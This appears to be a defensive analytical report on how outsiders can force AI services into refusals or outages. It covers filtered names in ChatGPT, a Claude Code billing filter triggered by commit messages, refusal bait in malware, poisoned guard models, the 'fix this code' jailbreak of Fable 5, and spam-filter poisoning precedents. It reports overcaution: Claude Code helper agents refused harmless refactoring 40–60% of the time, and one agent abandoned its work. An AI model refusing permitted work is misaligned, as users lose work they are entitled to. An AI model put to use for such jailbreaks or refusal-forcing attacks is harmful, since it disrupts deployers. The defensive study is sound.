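Evidence from live agents is limited. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher who didn't own two agents told each to answer the other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, and the loop didn't spread beyond the pair. In another test, a researcher correctly accused one of the agents of violating her privacy and pressed it until it agreed to leave the shared server and stopped helping other users. It stayed once its owner told it to. This wasn't a false alarm, but the agent's concern about harm again led it to stop work.

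### One signal to many agents, or one agent to the next

If n robots receive hazard alerts from one source and each stops with probability p, a false alert will stop np of them on average. The robots needn't be connected to each other, and cutting off the source ends the attack, though someone may have to restart them. A blocking message that spreads between agents needs only one way in, but each agent has to pass it on intact. Once it has spread, removing the original doesn't stop it, because any remaining copy can start it again.

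Ordinary refusal bait doesn't spread well between agents, because an agent that refuses to read a page usually passes on the refusal instead of the page, and an agent that stops altogether passes on nothing. Bait that gets past one agent may also lose its effect when that agent summarises it. *From Shield to Target* found that when agents in a chain rewrote text for the next agent, they removed security terms and instructions about how to reason but kept tables, headings and details such as dates.

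When agents share a guard model, planted text read by one agent can delay the others even if it never spreads to them. In one of that paper's tests, a supervising agent gave work to four others, and a single guard model checked them all. One poisoned document occupied the guard model for more than 12 minutes. The agents that had not read it waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the group's output fell by 23.3%.

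## Filters and suspensions that a provider applies to many customers at once

A deployer can delete a planted page or rewrite a system prompt, but it cannot control the provider's applications, billing or accounts. A provider can end every chat that contains a certain name, charge more when a certain word appears, suspend a whole company or withdraw a model from everyone. Some of these measures are unrelated to safety but still interrupt work. Text written by an outsider could have triggered at least two of the measures listed here.

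### The names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name David Mayer. According to 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer*, typing that name or the name of either of two law professors anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat, even in the middle of a conversation. Users got the same error when they wrote the name backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left.

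The programmer Simon Willison gives a likely reason for most of the blocks. He lists six blocked names in *3rd December 2024* (Willison, 2024) and notes that many belong to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. One of them, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented lurid stories, settled with OpenAI out of court. Blocking a name is a crude but quick way to stop a model from repeating false claims about someone. The block on "David Mayer" is harder to explain, because many people have that name and nobody showed which of them the filter was for.

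The filter was probably in the ChatGPT application and not in the model. *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that ChatGPT understood the name when it was encoded in base64, which turns text into a string of unreadable characters. A filter that searches for the ordinary spelling would miss the encoded name, while a model trained to avoid the name might well have recognised it. Willison also reports that the problem affected only OpenAI's consumer apps and not its API, through which deployers send requests. The filter therefore applied to everyone using ChatGPT but not to services that other companies had built on OpenAI's models.

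An outsider could use the filter to break someone else's session. Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, who hid a blocked name in faint type on a picture of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who saw only the equation might not have known why. An article in the AI Incident Database (2024) pointed out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

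Website owners later used Anthropic's test string against Claude in the same way. That string had no use beyond testing, so a deployer could safely delete it wherever it appeared, but deleting a person's name would damage news reports, court records and email. A filtered name also causes trouble without an attacker. The same article gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a student called David Mayer.

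OpenAI soon fixed the David Mayer block. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that it did so quietly, that several other names still caused the error, and that OpenAI wouldn't explain why. The reports from that week don't show whether OpenAI later lifted the other blocks.

### Words in a project's history that made Claude Code charge extra

In 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a filter that protected revenue rather than safety. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee for a certain amount of use and can buy "extra usage" beyond it. Other companies' agent programs, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, can run for hours and use far more computing power than a subscriber typing requests by hand. Everything-PR's *What Anthropic Said, Didn't, and What's Still Open* reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said the subscriptions weren't priced for this. Anthropic's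 software therefore checked for signs of such programs and billed their requests as extra usage, which could halt a customer's work.

The first public case involved Hermes. A user called sasha-id lost $200.98 in extra-usage credits while the subscription still showed 86% of its weekly allowance unused. In *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, Arthur describes how the user found the cause by testing parts of the project's history separately. A recent commit message, the short note programmers write to describe each saved change, mentioned a file called HERMES.md, and that alone moved every request to extra usage. Once the credits ran out, requests failed with an error.

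The filter looked for the exact name HERMES.md in recent commit messages. Neither hermes.md nor HERMES.txt triggered it, and a project could contain a file called HERMES.md and work normally if no recent commit message mentioned it.

Anthropic's support staff or software first told the user that the company couldn't compensate customers for such technical errors. After the complaint spread, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team who posts as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund and credits worth a month's subscription. He said support had no process for passing such a complex bug to engineers. In an explanation that another user quoted, he blamed the detection of third-party programs and the way Claude Code copies a project's status into the system prompt. That status included recent commit messages, so the filter wrongly flagged the project's own history as a sign of a third-party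 program.

### The OpenClaw reports

On 30 April 2026 the software developer Theo Browne reported that mentioning OpenClaw could cause similar failures. Other users tried to reproduce them. According to Arthur, one user created a project with an empty file and a single commit, whose message contained a label in OpenClaw's data format. When the user then sent Claude Code the word "hi", the session disconnected at once and the usage meter jumped to 100%. Another user said that a single "hi" had cost $0.20 in extra usage. Several others saw nothing unusual.

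The next day, Torchia ran a more systematic test, described in *I tried to reproduce the OpenClaw case in Claude Code*. Torchia made eight commits that mentioned OpenClaw with different spellings, capitalization and positions, and Claude Code version 2.1.126 accepted them all without an error or a visible extra charge. Torchia withdrew an earlier post that said Claude Code refused such commits, but didn't conclude that the original reports were false.

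That caution is justified, because none of the eight variants was the data label in the failing test. The Hermes filter had reacted only to an exact match, so an OpenClaw filter could have let the bare name through and still reacted to the label. Anthropic may also have changed the filter overnight or applied it only to some accounts. Torchia's result is good evidence that Claude Code didn't react to the word in general, at least on that version and account, but it is little evidence about the case that people had reported.

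Anthropic's public explanation covers Hermes more clearly than OpenClaw. Thariq gave it before Browne's post, although Everything-PR reports that it came afterwards. Anthropic confirmed a fix but didn't say whether it had removed the word search, narrowed it or added a warning. It also didn't publish the words the filter searched for or say which other parts of a project the filter checked, so a customer who wanted to examine a project in advance would not have known what to look for.

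### Whether a third party could have planted the words

In the Hermes case, a third party almost certainly could have triggered the filter against other customers. The filter reacted to text in a commit message, regardless of who had written it. An outsider could have contributed a small, useful correction to an open-source project and mentioned the file name in the commit message. Once the project accepted it, subscribers who downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code would have paid extra or, if they had no extra usage left, been unable to work. The reported OpenClaw failure would have allowed the same attack, but the evidence for that failure is weaker.

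Such an attack would have had limits. Project maintainers often rewrite commit messages when they accept a contribution, and newer commits would presumably have pushed the planted one out of the recent history that Claude Code read. Putting the file name on a web page would probably not have worked, because a file with that name in the project had no effect. The published accounts describe accidents and deliberate tests, but no use of the filter against other people.

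A separate fault in Claude Code caused actual refusals. Arthur describes a complaint from 16 April 2026 that version 2.1.111 attached a reminder to every file the agent read, with instructions to consider whether the file was malware and to refuse to improve the code. Its writers evidently meant the refusal to apply only to malware, but the wording didn't limit it to that. When one user was reorganising an ordinary program for routing web traffic, the helper agents that Claude Code had given parts of the job refused 40% to 60% of the time. The main agent, which had more context, usually interpreted the reminder as intended.

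Anthropic had said in February that an earlier form of this fault was fixed. No attacker was involved, and the files were harmless. Text that the provider had shipped to everyone using that version caused the refusals.

### Whether planted text can get an account suspended

A suspension does more damage than a filter because the customer loses access to all the provider's models, and possibly to its stored conversations too. Planted text could in principle cause a suspension. When someone posted Anthropic's test string on TomWikiAssist's talk page, the agent's logs recorded usage policy violations that the agent hadn't committed. If a provider counts such violations when deciding whom to suspend, an outsider could build up a false record against a customer. There is no documented case of a suspension caused this way.

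According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, suspended customers have to log in to reach the appeal form. Individual account holders can still export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, which cuts off members whose own accounts are in good standing. An attacker might therefore need to reach only one employee's agent to affect the whole organisation, but Anthropic doesn't say on that page how much unusual activity leads to a hold.

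Anthropic has suspended a whole company's accounts, apparently by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at Belo and restored them after about 15 hours. Belo's technology chief, Molina, said the email announcing the suspension didn't identify the policy Belo had allegedly broken. In NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation, claims CTO and issues warning*, he says that staff lost their integrations and conversation histories along with the model, and that the suspension was apparently a false positive.

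An employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar suspension in April 2026. According to alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, about 70 people woke up to suspension emails, and administrators had received no warning. Because each email offered an individual appeal, the employee first assumed the ban was personal and searched their own recent activity for a cause. The company was still waiting for an answer more than a day later. Neither company reported finding planted content, but neither knew what had triggered its suspension, so they could hardly have recognised an attack if there had been one.

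Customers of other providers have blamed lockouts on particular files or pages. In *Antigravity AI Ultra ($250/mo) Account Locked*, a user of Google's coding tool says that Google locked their account over an old folder with "openclaw" in its name. If that is right, a downloaded project containing such a folder might get someone else's account locked. In *Paying customer blocked by automated False Positive (Antigravity/Gemini CLI)*, another Google customer reports losing access immediately after asking the model to read a music retailer's privacy policy.

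The second case looks more like planted content, because the text came from outside, but a privacy policy is an unlikely trigger. The customer also says that Google suspected the use of third-party tools or resale, which is unrelated to the page's content, so the timing may have been a coincidence. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, an OpenAI customer suspects that harmless commands for moving a server led OpenAI to deactivate an organisation's account. Google and OpenAI have not confirmed any of these explanations, and suspended customers can usually only guess at the cause from what they did last.

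### The order that stopped Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a finding about one model led to a much wider suspension. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

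The US government's order didn't cover American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to using a narrow potential jailbreak as grounds for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

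The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to be restored separately, which Anthropic said would happen "as quickly as possible" without giving a date.

### What the reported jailbreak consisted of

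The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *Fix this code* that the finding reached the Trump administration partly through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to review the report, and she described it publicly in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

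According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known security flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. They turned its output into scripts that tested whether the fixes worked, which took several manual steps.

Moussouris argues that this was not a jailbreak, because finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can use the same information. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon was concerned about "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic says that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. These accounts may describe much the same material, since a script that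 tests a fix often attempts the attack that the fix should prevent.

The stronger argument against the order is that Fable 5 added little to what other models could already do. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the single exploit demonstration. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter saying that other available models could do this kind of code review. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it chose Moussouris as its reviewer. But the comparison with other models is specific, and security teams can check the general claim with models they already use.

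Officials had no agreed scale for rating the finding's severity. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak by how much more it lets someone do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The "fix this code" request would probably score low on the first measure and high on the last, especially after newspapers had printed it. A government that looked mainly at how easily anyone could repeat the request might decide differently from one that looked at what an attacker gained.

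### Whether someone could cause such a stop on purpose

The episode shows that a finding about one model can stop every service that depends on it, even if nobody plants text in those services. It is not evidence of an attack. No published account shows that Amazon's researchers wanted Anthropic to withdraw the model, and Kahn reports that their reason for testing it remains unclear.

Someone could try to repeat it deliberately. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a competitor or a hostile government could probably find one in almost any new model and report it. But they would have to persuade officials to act, and they could not count on the same reaction as in June, when other circumstances may have influenced the decision. Kahn cites an unnamed source who told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration considered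 a partisan Democrat, may have made matters worse.

When customers got the model back, it had a new classifier that Anthropic had added in response to the episode. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. The classifier's extra false positives partly support her prediction, and they affect customers who had nothing to do with the jailbreak.

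## How many services one trigger can stop

The withdrawal of Fable 5 stopped every service that ran on the model. The other cases affected fewer services, or would have, because they could only affect services that read planted text or depended on a particular component. The table compares the cases. The shared layer is what the affected services have in common.

| Case | Trigger | Shared layer | Access the attacker needs | How long the stop lasts | Who can repair it | Evidence |
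|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude test string | A published string | Anthropic's classifiers | Any text the model reads | Until someone cleans the history | The deployer, or Anthropic for everyone | In use until Anthropic's patch |
| Weapons text in malware | A comment about weapons | Similar refusal training, provider's classifiers | A file the scanner reads | One scan | The scanner's operator | In use, no named product defeated |
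| Short phrases | Near-nonsense words | One guard model | A template or fetched page, usually also the model's weights | Until someone deletes the phrase | The user or deployer | Tests |
| Blocking documents | A false story of danger or legal risk | A document collection, similar refusal training | Permission to add a document | Until someone deletes it | The collection's owner | Tests |
| Poisoned training data | A topic or chosen trigger | The model's weights | Training data or a shared adapter | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Whoever trained the model | Tests |
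| False hazard alerts | A spoken warning | The source of the sound | A nearby loudspeaker or a speech-recognition service | While the alerts play, plus any restart | The robot's operator | Simulation |
| Blocking messages | A message that agents repeat | A network of agents | One message to one agent | Until someone removes every copy | The deployer | Tests |
| Names in ChatGPT | A blocked name | OpenAI's consumer apps | Text or a picture ChatGPT reads | One chat | OpenAI | Accidents, one demonstration |
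| Claude Code billing | A file name in a commit message | Anthropic's billing filter | A contribution to a project | While the message is in recent history | Anthropic | Accidents, users' tests |
| Fable 5 withdrawal | A reported jailbreak | Access to the model | Influence over a government | Nearly three weeks | The government and Anthropic | Happened, no known attacker |

The two methods that attackers or website owners have used outside tests need only plain text in the right place. Methods that require tuning a phrase or poisoning training data have appeared only in tests. A shared layer can also speed up repair. Anthropic ended the test string's effect everywhere with one patch, whereas each deployer has to find and delete a trigger phrase in its own templates.

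### A simple estimate of reach

The expected number of services that a planted trigger stops is roughly:

S = N × r × p × u

Here N is the number of services running the model, r is the share that read the planted content, p is the chance that reading it triggers the safeguard, and u is the share that can't recover without help.

Suppose 1,000 services run on the same model, and an attacker plants refusal bait in the description of a popular software package. If 10% of the services read it, the safeguard fires 20% of the time, and half of the affected services can't recover, the attack stops 10 services:

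1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10

These shares are invented, and real ones vary widely. For Anthropic's test string, p was close to 1 wherever the string arrived intact. In Fetterman's tests of text aimed at malware scanners, the best techniques worked about 35% of the time, counting wrong verdicts as well as refusals. Anthropic documented a second test string, for checking how software handles hidden reasoning, but Frichette could not get it to work consistently.

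The share that reads the content is harder to estimate, because a service may open a file or page without passing all of it to the model. Many malware scanners extract the text from a file and send only that to the model. If the extraction drops the trigger, the service doesn't count towards r. An attacker can raise r by choosing a source that many services check automatically, such as new uploads to a package library.

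The last factor, u, depends on the deployer's code, but deployers often build on the same software frameworks. If a popular framework treats an empty refusal as a finished answer, u could be close to 1 for everyone who uses it.

The total loss also depends on how long each service is down. If the 10 services in the example each lose 12 hours, about as long as TomWikiAssist's operator needed to find the string, the total is 120 service-hours. If the provider withdraws the model, all 1,000 services are affected, including those the string never reached. Even if 90% of them can switch to another model, the other 100 lose 45,600 service-hours over 19 days, which is 380 times as much.

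The estimate also gives every stop equal weight. A blocking document may block the answer to only one question, while a suspension stops the whole service.

### What a shared safeguard adds

In the example, 100 services read the bait and the safeguard fires 20% of the time, so on average it fires in 20 of them. But if all 100 use the same safeguard and it reacts the same way each time, there is a 20% chance that all of them stop and an 80% chance that none do. (This leaves out recovery, which would reduce the numbers in the same proportion.)

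Now suppose the 100 services are split evenly over ten safeguards, and whether one fires has no bearing on the others. The average is still 20, but more than half of the services stop only if at least six of the ten safeguards fire:

P(6 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 10

This comes to about 0.6%. Sharing a safeguard therefore makes a large stop about 30 times as likely without changing the average.

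Sharing one safeguard also makes an attack easier to prepare. If each trigger has a 20% chance of beating any given safeguard, an attacker who can test triggers in advance has a 67% chance of finding, within five tries, one that beats the shared safeguard. With ten independent safeguards, the attacker would need about 175 tries for the same chance of finding a single trigger that beats more than half of them.

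An attacker could instead find a separate trigger for each of the ten safeguards and put them all on the same page. That takes roughly ten times as much searching as beating one safeguard, far less than one would expect from the 175 tries. But a long page of odd phrases would be easier to notice, and the phrases might interfere with each other.

### How independent real safeguards are

Safeguards from different developers are not independent, at least against text that makes sense to a reader. Li and colleagues found that their blocking documents tended to succeed or fail together on nine models. The number of models that each document blocked varied 3.2 times as much as it would have if the models had reacted independently. For n models whose outcomes all have the same correlation ρ, that ratio is:

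1 + (n − 1)ρ

A ratio of 3.2 for nine models implies a correlation of about 0.28, close to the average agreement of 0.249 that Li and colleagues measured directly. Choosing models from different developers didn't lower the correlation much. The strongest pattern the models shared had a strength of 3.29 for all nine models and 2.41 for six models from six developers. The same formula roughly applies to these strengths and gives a correlation of about 0.28 for both.

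With a correlation of 0.25, a trigger that fires one safeguard has a 40% chance of firing another, instead of 20%:

0.2 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4

The chance of a large stop also depends on how the correlation arises. The table's middle row uses a standard model, the beta-binomial, which assumes that triggers range smoothly from weak to strong and that a strong one is more likely to set off every safeguard.

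| Safeguards | None fire (%) | More than half of services stop (%) | All fire (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten, correlation 0.25 | 36 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Ten, independent | 11 | 0.6 | 0.00001 |

Another model assumes that a quarter of triggers produce the same result on every safeguard and the rest produce independent results. With the same correlation, it gives a 5% chance that a trigger stops more than half of the services. The chance under the two models is roughly 9 to 15 times the figure for independent safeguards, but well below the 20% for one shared safeguard. Under the beta-binomial model, an attacker would need about 11 tries to have a 67% chance of finding a trigger that stops most of the ten services, compared with 175 tries if the safeguards were independent.

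These numbers are rough, because Li and colleagues' documents worked much more than 20% of the time, and weaker triggers may have a different correlation. Splitting services across safeguards brings the share that stops closer to the average, so it prevents large stops only when the average is below half. Li and colleagues' documents exceeded that on Natural Questions, where those prepared against one model blocked about two-thirds of questions on the other eight. If a trigger has a two-thirds chance of firing any one safeguard, more than half of the services stop 67% of the time with one safeguard and 79% of the time with ten independent ones.

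By contrast, the tuned phrases that Zhang and colleagues prepared on Llama Guard 3 almost never worked on GPT-4o, and phrases found by querying Google's Gemini directly also had little success. If services were divided evenly among Llama Guard 3 and the four other models in the transfer test, the Llama Guard 3 phrases would block about half of their requests, compared with nearly all if every service used Llama Guard 3. A mix of safeguards therefore protects well against near-nonsense phrases and altered images, but much less well against a convincing story.

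### Earlier filters that attackers turned against their users

Network security had a similar problem two decades ago. An intrusion detection system compares network traffic with signatures, which are rules that describe attacks. As Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues explain in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, anyone who knows the signatures can overload the detector by sending harmless traffic that matches them. Commercial vendors therefore usually kept their signatures secret. Anthropic's test string and open guard models such as Llama Guard lacked that protection, because Anthropic published the string and anyone can download the models.

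Some systems wrote their own signatures to block new worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make such a system block the traffic of the network it was protecting. The attacker's computer first behaved suspiciously so that Autograph, the system they targeted, would start learning from its traffic. The computer then sent traffic resembling ordinary use, and Autograph wrote signatures that blocked ordinary use too.

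In a follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that these attacks can succeed even if each new signature is first tested on a sample of normal traffic. The test fails, they argued, when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they described two attacks that got past it. They also proposed measuring the damage with a method based on PageRank, which rates web pages by the links that lead to them. Weighting services in a similar way would improve the estimate of a trigger's reach, because stopping one service that many others depend on does more harm than stopping several isolated ones.

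AI providers also build safeguards based on reported attacks. Someone could report a jailbreak that closely resembles ordinary work, hoping that the provider's new classifier will block the ordinary work too. Something like this happened by accident when Anthropic responded to the "fix this code" report with a classifier that flagged routine programming more often. Chung and Mok's follow-up suggests that testing a new classifier on normal requests might not catch every such problem, but the comparison is loose because a classifier, unlike a simple traffic rule, can take context into account.

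Spam filters are a closer match for poisoned training data. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes learns a score for each word from the user's past mail. Leaving out a correction for rare words, the score is:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter classifies a message as spam or legitimate by combining the scores of its most informative words.

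Suppose an inbox has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 45 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.10, which counts towards a message being legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 messages containing the word, and the filter learns from them as examples of spam. The score rises to 0.70, so the filter becomes more likely to mark real invoices as spam.

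Nelson and colleagues did this to tens of thousands of words at once by filling each attack message with a whole dictionary. In one version, the dictionary was a list of common words from online discussion groups. When those messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attack messages were conspicuously long, though. At 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail combined.

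In the spam-filter scenario, an organisation trains one filter on all its users' mail, so a single attack affects all of them. Other organisations train their own copies, so the attacker has to send mail to each one. But the dictionary messages require no knowledge of the victim, so the attacker could send the same messages to every organisation.

Separate training does protect against simpler attacks. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that each user's filter learns different scores, so a spammer can't find one word that every filter treats the same way. But the article's title refers to a single-word attack on POPFile, one such filter, which presumably exploits a weakness in the program itself. This supports the reasoning that differences in one layer, such as the training data, don't help against an attack on another layer that all the copies share.

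These precedents show that attackers can turn a filter against its users, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. Nelson and colleagues, for example, ran their attack on a public collection of old email, not on a working mail system.

### Whether anyone has stopped many deployers at once

No published account of the cases in the table describes a deliberate attack that stopped many unrelated deployers at once. The Fable 5 withdrawal had that effect, but nobody has shown that it was an attack. OpenAI's name filter could end a chat for any ChatGPT user, but OpenAI created the filter itself, and the known cases were accidents or demonstrations.

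Anthropic's test string had perhaps the best chance of stopping many services at once, because it was public, reliable and easy to copy, but its best-documented victim was a single agent, TomWikiAssist. Website owners who used the string stopped AI visitors one at a time, on their own pages.

The Hades packages were in a public package library that many companies' scanners might read. On 12 June, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* that scanners skipped the malicious code. But neither Socket's analysis of Hades nor ESET's analysis of GuardBreaker named a scanner that the weapons text had stopped.

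No mass attack is known, which is fairly good evidence that nobody has stopped most of the services on a popular model, since customers would have noticed, as they did with Fable 5. It is weak evidence against smaller attacks. If bait stopped 10 services out of 1,000 for a few hours, some operators wouldn't notice, the others would probably blame a bug or a rate limit, and no one would connect the incidents.

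Many small attacks could also add up without anyone coordinating them. The comment that FRUITSHELL's author wrote for AI scanners later turned up in scripts by several unrelated groups. Fetterman notes that the scripts ranged from simple ones to an advanced collection called ROZESHELL. If a piece of refusal bait gained a reputation for working, it could spread by imitation in the same way.

### Who gains from a stop

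Most people with a clear reason to force refusals need to stop only one service and don't benefit from stopping thousands of others. A malware author wants a particular scanner to miss a file, and a company under audit wants the auditor's model to skip its documents. A business may want to hide bad reviews. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to discard rival bids.

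A wider stop would usually hurt them, because more victims means that someone finds the trigger sooner. Suppose each stopped service has a 1% chance per day of tracing the trigger and reporting it to the provider, which then removes it for everyone. With n stopped services, the average time until the first report is about:

T = 1 / (0.01 × n) days

If victims investigate independently and the provider acts at once, an attacker who stops one service can expect the trigger to last 100 days, while one who stops 50 can expect it to last about two days. Both attacks cause a total of about 100 service-days of disruption, so stopping more services doesn't increase the total. It also means that the one service the attacker cared about is back in two days instead of 100. A slow provider would make a wide attack more worthwhile.

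Narrow attacks are also harder to filter out. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that trains a small spam filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every dictionary message without wrongly rejecting any ordinary spam. But it couldn't recognise messages written to block one particular future email, because their harm didn't show up in the existing mail.

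To write those narrow messages, the attacker guessed words that the target email was likely to contain, such as the names of rival companies and their products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the target emails. An attacker who poisons a model to refuse one topic also benefits from a narrow target, because general benchmarks barely test that topic.

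Stopping many services at once makes more sense for an attacker who wants the outage itself. An extortionist could demand payment to end it, and a hostile government could time it for a crisis. A rival provider could gain customers if its own models didn't react to the same trigger. Someone releasing malware might need scanners to fail for only a few hours, so it wouldn't matter much if a provider removed the trigger the next day.

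An attacker might also want the victims to weaken their own safeguards. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack aimed to make a spam filter discard so much legitimate mail that its users would turn it off, letting the attacker's spam through. Deployers who suffered repeated forced refusals might likewise press their provider to loosen its safeguards or switch to a model with fewer, which would help people who want to use the model for harm.

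## How deployers and providers can contain forced refusals

A deployer usually can't change the safeguards on a provider's model, but it controls what text reaches them and what its own software does after a refusal. These two choices largely determine whether text planted by an attacker blocks one answer or halts the service.

### Before the model reads the text

A filter can remove known triggers from incoming text, but it has to cover more than the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, web search results and files. A file can therefore cause a refusal even if the user typed nothing alarming.

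When a filter finds a matching passage, deleting it and processing the rest is usually better than rejecting the whole item, since rejection gives the attacker the stoppage they wanted. A malware scanner should also keep a copy of the passage as evidence. Filters work well against a fixed string or an obvious request for weapons. They are much less effective against an invented court order, and the defences that Li and colleagues tried on such documents mostly failed.

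The deployer can also limit how much work one bad item can stop. Suppose an assistant is summarising 20 customer reviews, one of which contains refusal bait. If all 20 go into one request, a refusal blocks the whole summary. If the assistant summarises each review separately and then combines the results, it makes 21 requests instead of one but loses only one review. Frichette recommends keeping little conversation history, which similarly limits how many later requests the bait can affect. Telling the model that a file is evidence and not a request may also prevent some refusals, though a classifier may block the file anyway.

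### Recognising a refusal

Providers report refusals in different ways. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, and Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini API and *Safety and content filters* for its cloud platform.

| Service | What the deployer's software receives | Switch to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Automatic if the deployer sets it up |
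| OpenAI API | An error with a cybersecurity policy code | No automatic switch described |
| Google Gemini API | An error with a code such as "safety" | No automatic switch described |
| Google Cloud | No answer text, with a code for the reason | No automatic switch described |

OpenAI's error code may mean that OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access to the model because of suspicious activity. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, it may instead concern a single request. Software that treats every such error as one bad request could keep sending work to a model it can no longer use.

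Deployers need to check more carefully for refusals from Anthropic's hosted agents, because the stop reason for a refused turn can be an ordinary end of turn. Anthropic tells deployers to check a second field as well and to discard any partial answer, since half a list of security flaws can easily be mistaken for a complete one.

A refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text, so none of these signals covers it. Jordan and Campbell's team both found that searching for typical refusal phrases overcounts refusals. A better method is to require answers in a fixed form, such as one verdict from a short list, and to treat anything else as no verdict.

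### Why a refusal is neither "safe" nor "harmful"

Software that uses a model to classify items as "safe" or "harmful" can record refusals under a third verdict, "not assessed". If it records a refusal as "safe", an attacker can get malware past a scanner by adding text that triggers a refusal. If it records a refusal as "harmful", an attacker can get someone else's harmless project blocked by contributing a comment that contains such text. An item marked "not assessed" goes to another check and is logged as unexamined.

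The deployer still has to decide what happens to the item in the meantime. Let q be the chance that an unassessed item is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful one through, and D the cost of holding back a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper when:

q × H > (1 − q) × D

A malware scanner for a public software library should normally fail closed. A new package can wait an hour, so D is small, while malware could reach thousands of computers. Bait also raises q, because few legitimate packages contain a request for help with a nuclear weapon.

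Deciding whether to release an unchecked answer is harder for a medical information service. Suppose someone has taken several painkillers and asks whether another dose is safe. A model writes an answer from reference pages, but bait in one of those pages stops the guard model from checking it. The answer is probably right, so q is small, but a wrong answer could kill the person, and withholding the answer could also be dangerous.

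*From Shield to Target* also finds no good default for a guard model that runs out of its token allowance, but the medical service can prepare a fallback. When the guard fails, the service can withhold the model's answer, show an emergency number and dosage advice that a pharmacist approved beforehand, and pass the question to a person.

OpenAI advises that agents able to take sensitive cybersecurity actions should block those actions whenever review is unavailable. That wouldn't suit every machine, since a robot that ignores false alerts may also ignore real ones.

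### Removing the text and trying again

A plain retry usually fails, so the deployer has to remove or reword the text that caused the refusal, or clear the history. Clearing the history is quicker but loses work. If the software has recorded where each passage came from, it can find the bait by repeatedly halving the set of suspect passages and testing one half. With 16 retrieved documents, this takes four requests, provided that only one document contains bait and that it causes a refusal every time.

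As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some requests that a classifier refuses before the model produces any output, including those flagged for biology. An attacker who uses biology-related text to force refusals can therefore make the victim lose money as well as time. Anthropic says it charges for these requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. However, an attacker can produce false positives on demand by forcing refusals.

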